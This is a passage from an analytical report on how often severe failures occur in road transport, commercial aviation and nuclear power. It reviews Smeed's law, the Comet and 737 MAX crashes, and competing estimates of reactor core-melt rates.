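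D. C. Andreassen, writing in *Traffic Engineering and Control* in 1985, objected to the form of the relation. The number of vehicles appears on both sides, as the denominator of deaths per vehicle and the numerator of vehicles per person, so part of the fit comes from arithmetic alone. Suppose that the number of vehicles had no effect on deaths, and that every country had 15 road deaths per 100,000 people each year. Deaths per vehicle would then equal 0.00015 divided by vehicles per person. A graph of one against the other would show a perfect downward curve with an exponent of −1, which a reader could mistake for proof that countries learn to drive safely as they motorise.

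The data therefore add the difference between −1 and −2/3. This difference appears as the exponent of 1/3 in the second version of the formula, which means that doubling the number of vehicles raises deaths by 26% in a population of fixed size. This is an empirical claim, but a much less impressive one than the graph of deaths per vehicle suggests.

The formula later stopped holding in rich countries. It implies that deaths per head can never fall while vehicles per head are rising. Japan's road deaths peaked in 1970, and by 2008 its deaths per head had fallen to a quarter of their earlier level. In 2021 the United States had 0.85 vehicles per person, for which the formula gives 28 deaths per 100,000 people, more than twice the actual 13. The geographer John Adams still defended the relation in his 1995 book *Risk*, using evidence from 62 countries. The formula may well still roughly describe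 countries with few vehicles, but it fails as a forecast for countries that already have many.

### The income at which deaths per head turn down

Smeed compared different countries. In *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth* (World Bank working paper, 2003; journal article, 2005), Kopits and Cropper asked what happens within a country as it grows richer. They point out that forecasting from differences between countries means assuming that Indonesia will have Greece's safety record once it has Greece's income.

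Their data cover 88 countries from 1963 to 1999, each with at least ten years of figures on road deaths. They modelled the logarithm of deaths per head as a function of the logarithm of income per head, plus a time trend and a separate constant for each country. The constant accounts for under-reporting that stays the same over time, but reporting that improves as a country gets richer would still distort the result.

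*Traffic Death Around the World*, published in *Resources*, reports that road deaths per head rise with income, peak and then decline. Some formal models of dangerous technologies produce the same shape. The death rate peaks at an income of about $8,600 in 1985 international dollars, roughly that of most European countries in the early 1970s. In its estimates, vehicles per head keep rising with income, though more slowly, so the decline must come from falling deaths per vehicle.

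The $8,600 estimate depends on how the model is specified. Kopits and Cropper estimated eight versions, and the turning point ranged from $4,825 to $10,784. Most of the spread comes from how the versions treat time. The turning point is about $6,100 or below when all countries share one time trend. Giving each region its own trend attributes part of the decline in rich countries to the passing years instead of income, and the turning point rises in most versions. Income rose over time in nearly all of these countries, so the data can't separate the two effects cleanly. I would trust the shape of the curve much more than the dollar figure.

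The model implied that road deaths in high-income countries would fall by about 28% between 2000 and 2020, but American deaths fell by only 7%.

### Why a mile of driving became less deadly

To separate the possible causes, Kopits and Cropper (2008), in *Why Have Traffic Fatalities Declined in Industrialised Countries?*, started from how crashes happen. A crash requires two road users in the same place at the same time, and neither avoids the other. This gives different formulas for people on foot and people in vehicles. With constants left out, they are:

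pedestrian deaths per km driven ∝ W × q × u × g / L

occupant deaths per km driven ∝ (q² × M + q × e) × h / L

Here L is the length of the road network, M is the total distance driven, and W is the total distance walked. A driver fails to avoid a crash with probability q, and a pedestrian with probability u. The letter e stands for hazards that cause single-vehicle crashes, such as an unexpected bend. The chance that a crash kills the pedestrian is g, and the chance that it kills the occupant is h.

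Each proposed explanation changes a different term. Longer road networks raise L, and sober or experienced drivers have a lower q. Seat belts and stronger car bodies lower h. Medicine lowers both g and h, so it reduces deaths without preventing crashes. Heavier traffic has the opposite effect because a larger M brings more vehicles into each other's path. This raises occupant deaths per kilometre but not pedestrian deaths, so pedestrian deaths per kilometre should fall faster than occupant deaths.

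In the industrialised countries for which the paper gives trends, total road deaths fell by an average of 35% between 1970 and 1999, although the distance driven more than tripled. Deaths per kilometre driven fell by 86% for pedestrians and cyclists and by 76% for vehicle occupants. In Greece, however, total occupant deaths rose by 150% over roughly this period, even though occupant deaths per kilometre fell by 65%.

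Using data for 32 countries from 1963 to 2002, Kopits and Cropper attribute the fall in occupant deaths per kilometre mainly to less alcohol abuse, better medical services and a smaller share of young drivers. If they are right, engineering was not the main reason motor vehicles became safer. People aged 15 to 24 have the highest death rate from traffic crashes in virtually every country, so an ageing population will improve a country's record even if its cars, roads and laws stay the same.

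The pedestrian figures are harder to explain, and their models don't account for part of the long decline. Some of the decline is surely because fewer people walk. Pedestrians and cyclists made up about 37% of road deaths in these countries in 1970 and 26% in 1999. People who switch from walking or cycling to driving are better protected in a crash, so the switch itself lowers the number of deaths per crash. Smeed had already noticed this in 1949.

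I don't think the absence of vehicle design from the list of main causes shows that it mattered little. Manufacturers sell similar cars across the industrialised world, so a better design reaches many countries within a few years of each other. In a comparison between countries, its effect will therefore tend to appear as part of the general trend over time. These time trends are large in the simpler models, which include only income and time, with occupant deaths per kilometre falling by about 4% a year at a given level of income. Better cars could explain a good part of that fall, as could better roads.

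### Do drivers spend the safety they gain?

Smeed's own explanation for his formula was gloomier. He thought that people drive recklessly until deaths reach the highest number they will tolerate, and only then take more care. If he was right, people would mostly respond to a safer car by driving faster.

The economist Sam Peltzman tested a version of this idea in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). American law began requiring seat belts, padded dashboards, collapsible steering columns and other safety devices in new cars during the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman argued that these studies ignored changes in how people drive, since a driver who is less likely to die in a crash risks less by hurrying and so hurries more. He used the years before regulation to project what death rates would have been without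 it, and found that actual rates were no lower. He estimated that riskier driving had offset virtually all of the devices' benefit.

A complete offset requires a large change in behaviour. If the devices cut the chance that a crash kills an occupant by a sixth, drivers have to crash 20% more often to cancel the benefit. A padded dashboard doesn't protect pedestrians, so their deaths should rise by about 20% if collisions with them increase as much as other crashes. Peltzman found signs of such a rise in national figures over time, but not in his comparison of states.

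In 1975, it was hard to tell from the American data whether federal standards had reduced deaths per mile, because the answer depended on the baseline. The rate fell by just under 4% a year between 1966 and 1972, as the new standards came in. It had fallen at the same pace between 1947 and 1961 without any federal standards, so compared with that period regulation appears to have had no effect. Compared with the five years before 1966, when the rate was rising, regulation looks like a success.

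Later researchers could make better comparisons because American states passed seat-belt laws at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) used these differences and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, with no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless. But the benefit was smaller than the federal government had assumed, so the engineers' figures were too optimistic even if Peltzman's explanation was wrong.

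The international record also counts against a complete offset. Safer cars were expected to lead drivers to endanger pedestrians more, but pedestrian deaths per kilometre fell faster than occupant deaths. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a decline in walking would produce the same pattern. Some offset probably exists. It is most likely to appear in racing, and Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) reported that drivers in the American NASCAR series raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. But racing drivers are paid to take risks for speed, and most commuters have less to gain from doing so.

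### Fewer miles and more deaths, 2020–2022

Behaviour can raise the death rate without any change in the cars, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives quarterly deaths and death rates back to 2014. In the second quarter of 2020, almost exactly as many people died as a year earlier (9,164 compared with 9,193), although the figures imply that Americans drove about a quarter less. The rate per 100 million miles rose from 1.09 to 1.43.

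Vehicles had fewer chances to meet on emptier roads, so M in the formula for occupants fell. Another term must have risen by more than enough to offset this. The most likely candidates are the chance that a driver fails to avoid a crash and the chance that the crash kills. Drivers tend to go faster on open roads, which raises both. Smart Cities Dive (2026), in its account of the rise, cites a report by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety on speeding, distraction and aggressive driving. The mix of drivers may also have changed, if cautious people stayed at home and reckless ones kept driving.

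Traffic recovered in 2021, but the death rate still reached 1.38 that year and was 1.34 in 2022. Had the 2019 rate of 1.11 continued, about 22,000 fewer people would have died from 2020 to 2022. Deaths then fell for 15 quarters in a row, and NHTSA puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, the second lowest on record after 1.08 in 2014. The rate is therefore back to about its 2019 level, but it has not improved since 2014.

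The decline continued into 2026. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published in November, estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of the year, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.05 in the first half of 2025. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 18,460 deaths for the same six months. This figure is 10% higher largely because the Council counts deaths within a year of a crash and includes private property, while NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road. Both sources show a fall of 2% or slightly more, but comparing one year from NHTSA with the next from the Council would show a change several times larger than the real one.

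Better vehicles may bring the death rate down further, though perhaps slowly. A federal standard will require automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles, and NHTSA expects it to prevent 362 deaths a year once fully phased in, less than 1% of the 2024 total. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the agency postponed the deadline by two years in November. Alcohol-impaired drivers were involved in 11,904 of the deaths in 2024, about 30% of the total. Driverless cars could remove that cause if their own crash rates prove low enough.

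## Airliners: a long decline, with setbacks when designs change

Airliners seldom crash, but one crash can kill everyone aboard. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) counted eight fatal accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025. With so few accidents, the loss of one full aircraft can largely determine a year's death toll, so chance affects the annual toll far more than it does for road deaths. In this section, a severe failure is an accident that kills at least one person, although several of the best sources instead measure a passenger's chance of dying.

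### Five decades of falling risk

"Airline safety: Still getting better?", a 2024 paper by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT, traces passenger deaths per boarding back to 1968, using data from the Flight Safety Foundation, the World Bank and IATA. It counts deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and separately estimates deaths from COVID-19 caught on board. The risks below come from MIT News' *Study*. The last column is calculated from them, using the midpoints of the periods.

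| Period | Death risk per boarding | Deaths per million boardings | Yearly fall since previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | 2.9 | |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 1.3 | 7% |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.77 | 5% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.37 | 7% |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 0.13 | 10% |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 0.073 | 7% |

The risk fell 39-fold, or about 7% a year, which halves it roughly every decade. American road deaths per mile fell less than half as fast. The decline continued through the pandemic, even though airlines laid off experienced staff and later hired in a hurry. Gallagher's *Steady Improvement* (2024) gives a risk of 1 in 11.1 million from January 2018 to February 2020 and 1 in 17 million from March 2020 to December 2022.

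Risk varies widely between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record. The two safer groups, which include China, India, Brazil, the United States and most of Europe, each had a risk of about 1 in 80 million in 2018–22. The risk in the remaining countries was 36.5 times that of the safest group, or about 1 in 2.2 million, which is higher than the world average in 1998–2007.

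Even the figure of 1 in 80 million depends heavily on one crash. The two safer groups lost 153 passengers in seven accidents, and 123 of them died on a China Eastern flight in 2022. Without that crash, the risk would have been about 1 in 400 million.

### What to count

Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, preferred a slightly different measure, the death risk per flight:

death risk per flight = sum of the shares of passengers killed / number of flights

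If 10 million flights include one crash that kills everyone aboard and another that kills a tenth of the passengers, a passenger's risk of being killed on a flight is 1.1 in 10 million. The calculation uses the share of passengers killed, so a full aircraft and a half-empty one count equally, and good evacuation lowers the risk. The risk is calculated per flight because a flight's length hardly affects it. Of 15 fatal accidents on scheduled American domestic jets between 1987 and 2006, only one began at cruising altitude.

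Counting all accidents can give the wrong direction for the trend in danger, even though the larger numbers make the yearly figures steadier. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, American domestic jet accidents more than doubled, while accidents that killed over half the passengers fell by a factor of eight.

IATA's rate for all accidents was 1.32 per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024. IATA (2025) originally published 1.13 for 2024, before the association revised its criteria and flight counts. Comparing the two press releases therefore suggests a rise of 17%, but the like-for-like figures show a fall of 7%. Inflation also distorts the rate over time, because IATA counts an event as an accident if damage exceeds $1 million and has not raised that threshold since 2005, so milder damage now qualifies.

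The rate of fatal accidents depends less on such definitions. IATA puts it at one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, a fall of about 5% a year. That is slower than the 7% in Barnett's series, but the 2021–25 rate is based on only about 31 accidents, and its 95% interval runs from one per 3.9 million flights to one per 8.2 million. A steady 7% fall would have brought the rate to one per 6.7 million, which is inside that interval, so these figures don't show that the decline has slowed.

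Yearly deaths fluctuate even more. Deaths on board rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, and two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for 305 of the 2025 deaths. Cirium's *Airline Safety Review 2024* (2025) describes 2024 as the second-safest year on record by fatal accidents per flight, yet that year's death toll was the highest since 2018. Most of the 2024 deaths came from a Jeju Air crash on 29 December, which would have counted towards 2025 if it had happened three days later.

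### Better designs, or better use of the same design?

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations by technology:

| Generation | What was new | In service from | Fatal accidents per million flights (ten-year average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early jets, with dials and simple autopilots | 1952 | 2.45 (about 1981) |
| 2 | More elaborate autopilot and automatic throttle | 1964 | 1.11 (about 2008) |
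| 3 | Electronic displays, better navigation, terrain warnings | 1980 | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | Fly-by-wire | 1988 | 0.04 (2025) |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and can limit commands that would make the aircraft stall.

The rate falls about 60-fold down the last column, but design explains only part of that. The first two figures are decades older than the others, and airports, training and air traffic control improved in between. Compared in the same year, generation 3's rate is 3.5 times generation 4's. Some of that gap may reflect who flies the older jets and where. Airbus aircraft make 79% of generation 4 flights, so the company has a commercial interest in the comparison.

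The kinds of accident that declined are better evidence that design mattered. Generation 3 airliners had better navigation and terrain warnings, and crashes in which pilots flew a controllable aircraft into the ground fell by 87% from generation 2. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that fatal losses of control fell by 91% from generation 3 to generation 4, whose computers guard against loss of control. Better training or airports alone would probably not have produced reductions so closely matched to the new equipment.

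Improvement within a generation was also large. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, found that the death risk per flight on the established American airlines fell by a factor of four between the early 1970s and 1977–86. Generation 3 jets arrived only in 1980, so these airlines mostly flew first- and second-generation jets throughout. In Airbus's figures those two generations differ by a factor of about 2.2, so even a complete switch would probably not explain the whole gain. How an airline operates its jets also matters. New American jet airlines that started after deregulation had, as a group, twelve times the death risk of the established ones in 1979–86, although most of them had no fatal accidents.

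Replacing old jets should continue to help. Generation 4 jets made 59% of flights in 2025, and generation 3 jets made nearly all the rest. At the rates in the table, that mix averages about 0.08 fatal accidents per million flights. A fleet of only generation 4 jets would halve that average. Airbus has not yet included the crash of Air India 171, a generation 4 jet, because investigators have not classified the cause. Including it would raise that generation's rate by less than 0.01.

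### The Comet, 1952–1954

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952. It cruised much faster than propeller airliners and at up to about 40,000 feet, where the air is too thin to breathe. The cabin therefore had to hold a pressure about 8 psi above that outside, well above what earlier airliners needed. The stress in the skin of a pressurised cabin follows the same formula as the stress in a boiler shell. But a cabin is pressurised and depressurised on every flight, and this repeated loading can cause metal fatigue, in which a crack grows at a stress far below the one that would burst the cabin outright.

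Propeller airliners had given little warning of the problem, because they flew lower with less pressure in the cabin. De Havilland tested for fatigue, and a section of fuselage withstood more than 16,000 simulated flights. However, the engineers had earlier loaded the same section to twice its working pressure. This stretched the metal slightly at the points of highest stress and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in passenger aircraft.

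A Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953, and another broke up near Elba in January 1954. BOAC stopped its Comet flights, made dozens of modifications to address possible causes such as fire, and resumed service in March. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, and the authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

Investigators at Farnborough then put a complete Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, counting those the aircraft had already made. The two aircraft lost in 1954 had made 1,290 and 900 flights. Stress near the corners of the windows and other openings was far higher than the designers had calculated.

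BOAC's nine original Comets made roughly 1,000 flights each, and French airlines flew some more. If the total was about 10,000 flights, three fatal accidents give a rate of 300 per million flights, with a 95% interval from 62 to 877. Even the lower limit is 25 times the later rate for generation 1 jets. If there were twice as many flights, the lower limit would still be 12 times that rate. De Havilland returned in 1958 with a redesigned Comet that had thicker skin and rounder windows, and other manufacturers used the published findings in their own designs.

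### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2017–2019

The 737 MAX looked like a much smaller step. It was a new version of an aircraft that had flown since the 1960s, and Airbus lists it in generation 3. Boeing fitted larger engines further forward on the wing, which changed how the aircraft behaved when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically.

MCAS read the nose angle from one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds and switch off the electric trim, the motor that MCAS used to move the tail. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and told airlines that pilots of earlier 737s needed no simulator training for the MAX. Decades of safe flights in earlier 737s provided little evidence about this risk, because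 those planes had no MCAS.

Lion Air 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the same malfunction, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

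By then the MAX had made roughly half a million flights. Two fatal accidents give a rate of 4 per million flights, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 14. At the generation 3 average of 0.14, there would be about a 1 in 400 chance of two or more accidents in that many flights. The best estimate for the MAX is similar to the death risk on an average airline flight around 1970, so the new software seems to have undone nearly half a century of safety progress for this model.

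After the first crash, the crash count alone was much weaker evidence. Over perhaps 200,000 flights, an ordinary generation 3 jet would have had about a 3% chance of at least one fatal accident, and manufacturers introduce enough new models that one will sometimes crash that early by chance. The flight recorder provided stronger evidence, because it showed the software repeatedly pushing the nose down. As with the Comet, passengers flew again after a partial remedy, before the designers had removed the cause.

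The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The revised software compares readings from both sensors, acts only once for each event and leaves the pilot enough control to overcome it. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator. The world death rate had continued to fall despite the MAX, which made only a small share of all flights. The rate for the whole industry can therefore fall even while one new model is many times more dangerous than the rest.

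### How aviation learns from failures

The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, requires the country where an accident happens to investigate it in order to prevent others. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the rules require. The share ranged from 19% in Africa to 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics. Africa also has the highest accident rate, but the CIS rate is well above the world average, so completing reports doesn't guarantee safety.

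Near misses offer many more lessons than crashes, if somebody passes them on. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a hill, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill about six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. Partly in response, the United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Crews report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA then removes their names and circulates the lessons. Hospitals later adopted error reporting, but their systems rarely communicate with one another, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

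Observers can also look for errors that nobody reports. *On error management* describes a project that placed experts in the cockpit on more than 3,500 normal flights, where they recorded an average of two errors per flight. If that average held today, crews would make about 11 million errors for each fatal accident. Nearly all of these errors cause no harm, and investigators can study how crews catch them without waiting for a crash.

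When an investigation finds a design fault, a regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order to inspect or repair every aircraft of the type. Because these aircraft share a design, they all have the flaw, but the same repair works across the fleet. The benefit depends on whether regulators act soon enough and address the right cause, as the MAX showed.

Before an aircraft carries passengers, the manufacturer must also persuade a regulator to certify it. Test flights are far too few to establish the very low failure rate required, so regulators must rely on predictions of reliability. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2016) argues that such predictions cannot work in principle, but that they succeed for airliners because manufacturers change proven designs cautiously and draw on long experience in service. On this view, the Comet was dangerous because so much of it was new. The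 MAX is a harder case, because most of its design was old and the risk from the new part was underestimated during certification.

### Does improvement stop at one in ten million?

In 2001 the French safety researcher René Amalberti argued that the safest systems stop improving once they reach about one disaster per ten million operations. He thought that more rules, procedures and incident reports could then keep a system as safe as it was but not make it safer.

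According to *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005), an industry that wants to become ultrasafe must limit its maximum performance, reduce its workers' autonomy, and make its professionals interchangeable, as airline pilots are to their passengers. Once an industry is very safe, the public finds its rare accidents intolerable, and managers may respond with rules that mainly protect themselves from blame.

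The limit itself is less well defined. A slide in Amalberti (2016), in *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, carries the words "No system beyond this point" on a scale that ends at one in a million, ten times the earlier level. The unit also matters, since a risk per boarding, per flight and per hour can differ several-fold. These are the airline figures on the measures used above:

| Measure | Period | Rate per ten million |
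|---|---|---|
| Death risk per flight, established US airlines | 1977–86 | 0.9 |
| Death risk per flight, domestic jets in developed countries | 2000–06 | 0.14 |
| Death risk per boarding, world | 2008–17 | 1.3 |
| Death risk per boarding, world | 2018–22 | 0.7 |
| Death risk per boarding, two safer groups of countries | 2018–22 | 0.13 |
| Fatal accidents per flight, world | 2021–25 | 1.8 |
| Fatal accidents per flight, generation 4 jets | 2016–25 | 0.4 |

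These rates suggest that one in ten million is not a firm barrier. The established American airlines had reached it well before Amalberti wrote, and by 2000–06 domestic jets in developed countries were about seven times safer than that. Only the worldwide rate of fatal accidents is still clearly above the supposed limit, and it combines very safe airlines with much more dangerous ones. The number of accidents also kept falling. Paul Hayes, director of safety at the aviation data firm Cirium, reports an average of 14.7 accidents with passenger deaths a year in 2000–09, 8.6 in the 2010s and 3.6 in the five years to 2024.

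Amalberti's explanation may be sounder than his number. If existing methods stop producing improvements, new technology could still carry an industry past the limit, as generation 4 jets probably did for aviation. Improvement could also stop in future, but five years of data would probably not be enough to tell. With 200 million flights over the next five years, a constant rate would produce about 36 fatal accidents, and a rate that kept falling by 7% a year would produce about 25. Chance alone moves such counts by five or six.

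## Nuclear power: estimating the rate of rare disasters

Nuclear power has few uses besides generating electricity and powering ships, and economists seldom class it as a general-purpose technology. This report includes it because it has probably the best-studied record of failures that are both very rare and very severe. Airliners still have several fatal accidents a year, so a trend becomes visible within a decade or two, but power reactors have had so few disasters that researchers disagree about whether to count four or ten.

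In this section, a severe failure is a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and at least partly melts. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a loss of cooling can wreck a reactor that is already off. The unit of exposure is the reactor-year, or one reactor operating for one year. Because melts are rare, some researchers also study a wider class of events, such as those that cost at least $20 million.

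### Estimates built up from component failures

The designers of the first power reactors had no accidents to count, so they estimated the danger from the failure rates of individual parts, a method engineers now call probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst lists the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and works out which further failures would have to follow before the core overheats. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each sequence and adds the results to get the yearly chance of core damage.

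*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes a 1966 estimate by General Electric that put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year. Three major subsystems would all have to fail, and each was expected to fail once in 100 years, so General Electric multiplied the three probabilities. This is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. In March 2011, a tsunami disabled twelve of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan at once. If each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of twelve failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. But if a wave that high comes once in 1,000 years, the yearly chance was one in 1,000, or 100 million times higher, however reliable each generator was.

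Modern assessments do allow for the common causes that analysts think of. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the assessment for Switzerland's Leibstadt plant covers more than 200 starting events, including earthquakes and aircraft crashes, and about 21,700 basic events, such as component failures and human errors. But nobody can prove that such a list is complete. In the United States, the regulator's models missed 30% of the significant near-accidents between 2000 and 2010.

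Raju and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, quote these built-up estimates:

| Estimate | Reactor-years per core-damage accident |
|---|---|
| US Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 20,000 |
| US regulator, average of five plants, 1990 | 11,000 |
| Electric Power Research Institute, US plants, 2008 | 50,000 |
| Areva, for its new EPR design | 1.4 million |
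| Westinghouse, for its new AP1000 design | 2 million |
| Indian operator, for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam | 10 million |

By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and Raju counts eight reactors with core damage. At Areva's rate, the expected number would have been 0.01. Even on assumptions that favour the industry, he puts the probability that the true rate is one in 10 million or lower at about 4 × 10^−24. The conflict remains when he assumes that safety improved exponentially over time or varied widely between regions.

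This rules out the makers' figures as a description of the reactors that have run so far. It is weaker evidence about the new designs, because all eight accidents happened in older reactors. Many assessments also cover only normal operation and faults inside the plant, as *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) acknowledges, so specialists argue that comparing them with the full accident record is unfair. This objection doesn't apply to Westinghouse's figure, which includes floods, extreme winds and earthquakes.

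A more recent estimate, in Duffey's *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2024), avoids part of the problem by starting from the loss of power, whatever caused it. It uses data on actual severe power losses, nuclear and non-nuclear, instead of generic failure rates for components. The resulting probability of core damage is 2 to 200 times higher than the figures in reactor makers' recent licensing submissions.

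### Counting the core melts

The alternative is to divide the number of melts by the number of reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count four melts in power reactors up to the end of 2011: Chapelcross in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima. Four melts in 14,766 reactor-years is about one per 3,700. With so few events, the 95% Poisson interval is wide, from one per 1,442 reactor-years to one per 13,548.

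Other researchers get different rates from much the same history:

| Study | What it counts | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | All partial melts, including some experimental reactors | 10 | 1,450 |
| Raju | Commercial reactors, Fukushima as three | 8 | 1,900 |
| Raju | Commercial reactors, Fukushima as one | 6 | 2,500 |
| Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues | Major core damage only, Fukushima as three | 5 | 3,000 |
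| Rose and Sweeting | Power reactors, Fukushima as one | 4 | 3,700 |

Much of the disagreement is about small melts. At Saint-Laurent in France in 1969, 50 kg of the reactor's more than 100 tonnes of fuel melted. Raju includes this accident, while *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) treats it as a near miss. Raju also lists a partial meltdown at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989, where Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues say the fuel overheated without melting. All five rates lie inside Rose and Sweeting's interval, the highest only just, so the small number of accidents causes more uncertainty than the definition does.

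Fukushima can count as one accident or three, depending on what is being estimated. Three reactors melted down, so an estimate of the expected number of wrecked reactors should count three. But the Poisson calculation requires independent events, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so Rose and Sweeting count one.

Their worldwide forecast assumes that 443 reactors run for 25 years, for a total of 11,075 reactor-years. At one melt per 3,700 reactor-years, the expected number of melts is 2.99, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 7.7. The chance of at least one melt is 1 − e^(−2.99), or 95%, at the central estimate and 56% at the lower end of the interval.

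The forecast of three melts assumes that every reactor is as dangerous as the average reactor of the past, including the small early ones. If reactors have become safer, the forecast is too high, but it would take many years without a melt to show this. At the central rate, 443 reactors would still have a 17% chance of running for 15 years without a melt, so such a period would be only mild evidence of a lower rate.

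The same arithmetic tests the older built-up estimates more fairly, because they described reactors like those in the record. If the 1975 figure of one in 20,000 had been right for the whole world, the chance of four or more melts by 2011 would have been about 0.7%. For the 1990 average of one in 11,000, it would have been about 5%. These estimates were probably too low by a factor of three to five. The makers' figures would be much further off if applied to the same reactors. However, both estimates were for American plants, and only one of the four melts happened in the United States.

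### How much one accident should change the estimate

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque asked how far Fukushima should have raised the estimated rate, and found that the answer depends almost entirely on the model. They used the list of ten melts in the table above and compared the estimates for 2010 and 2011:

| Model | One melt per, 2010 | One melt per, 2011 | Rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1,620 reactor-years | 1,500 | 1.08 |
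| Record combined with a built-up estimate | 2,460 | 2,280 | 1.08 |
| Steady trend over time | 103,000 | 31,000 | 3.3 |
| Recent years weighted more | 22,600 | 510 | 44 |

Assuming a constant rate of core melts, Fukushima raised the estimated rate by 8%. The number of melts rose from nine to ten, an increase of 11%, but the extra year of reactor operation partly offset this. A reactor-year from 1960 counts the same as one from 2010, so the estimate doesn't account for half a century of changes in design and operation.

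An analyst can also treat a built-up estimate as if it were a small amount of experience. If the estimate is equivalent to a accidents in b reactor-years, and the record adds k accidents in E reactor-years, the combined rate is

rate = (a + k) / (b + E)

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque treat the American estimate of 1990 as equivalent to observing one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Adding ten core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years gives 11 in 25,000, or roughly one in 2,300. This method makes explicit how much weight the analyst gives the engineers' estimate. If they had entered the 1990 estimate as 100 accidents in a million reactor-years, which is the same rate, the ten melts would have raised it by only about 8%. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) had earlier used the same idea to combine near misses with the Reactor Safety Study, which they treated as an expert's opinion.

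In the trend model, the rate falls by about 11% a year. Half of the ten core melts happened before 1970, when few reactors existed, and several of those were in experimental reactors. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to the industry moving away from experimental designs rather than operating ordinary reactors more safely.

In the last model, each year multiplies the weight of earlier accidents and reactor-years by 0.81, so an accident ten years ago counts about an eighth as much as one today. By 2010 the latest melt on the list was 21 years old and had almost no weight. The estimate was therefore very low, and one new accident, Fukushima, raised it 44-fold. The paper's abstract calls this a factor of ten, which doesn't match its results. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer this model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that all past years are equally informative.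 They think the large jump is realistic because Fukushima revealed weaknesses that other plants probably share, such as outdated assumptions about natural hazards.

The direction seems right, but the size is hard to believe. A rate of one in 510 reactor-years would mean 0.85 core melts a year among 433 reactors, whereas there had been only ten in more than half a century. A model that discounts the past this quickly suits failures that happen every year, but for those that happen once a decade or less often, it discards most of the evidence between one accident and the next.

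### Whether operators learned from experience

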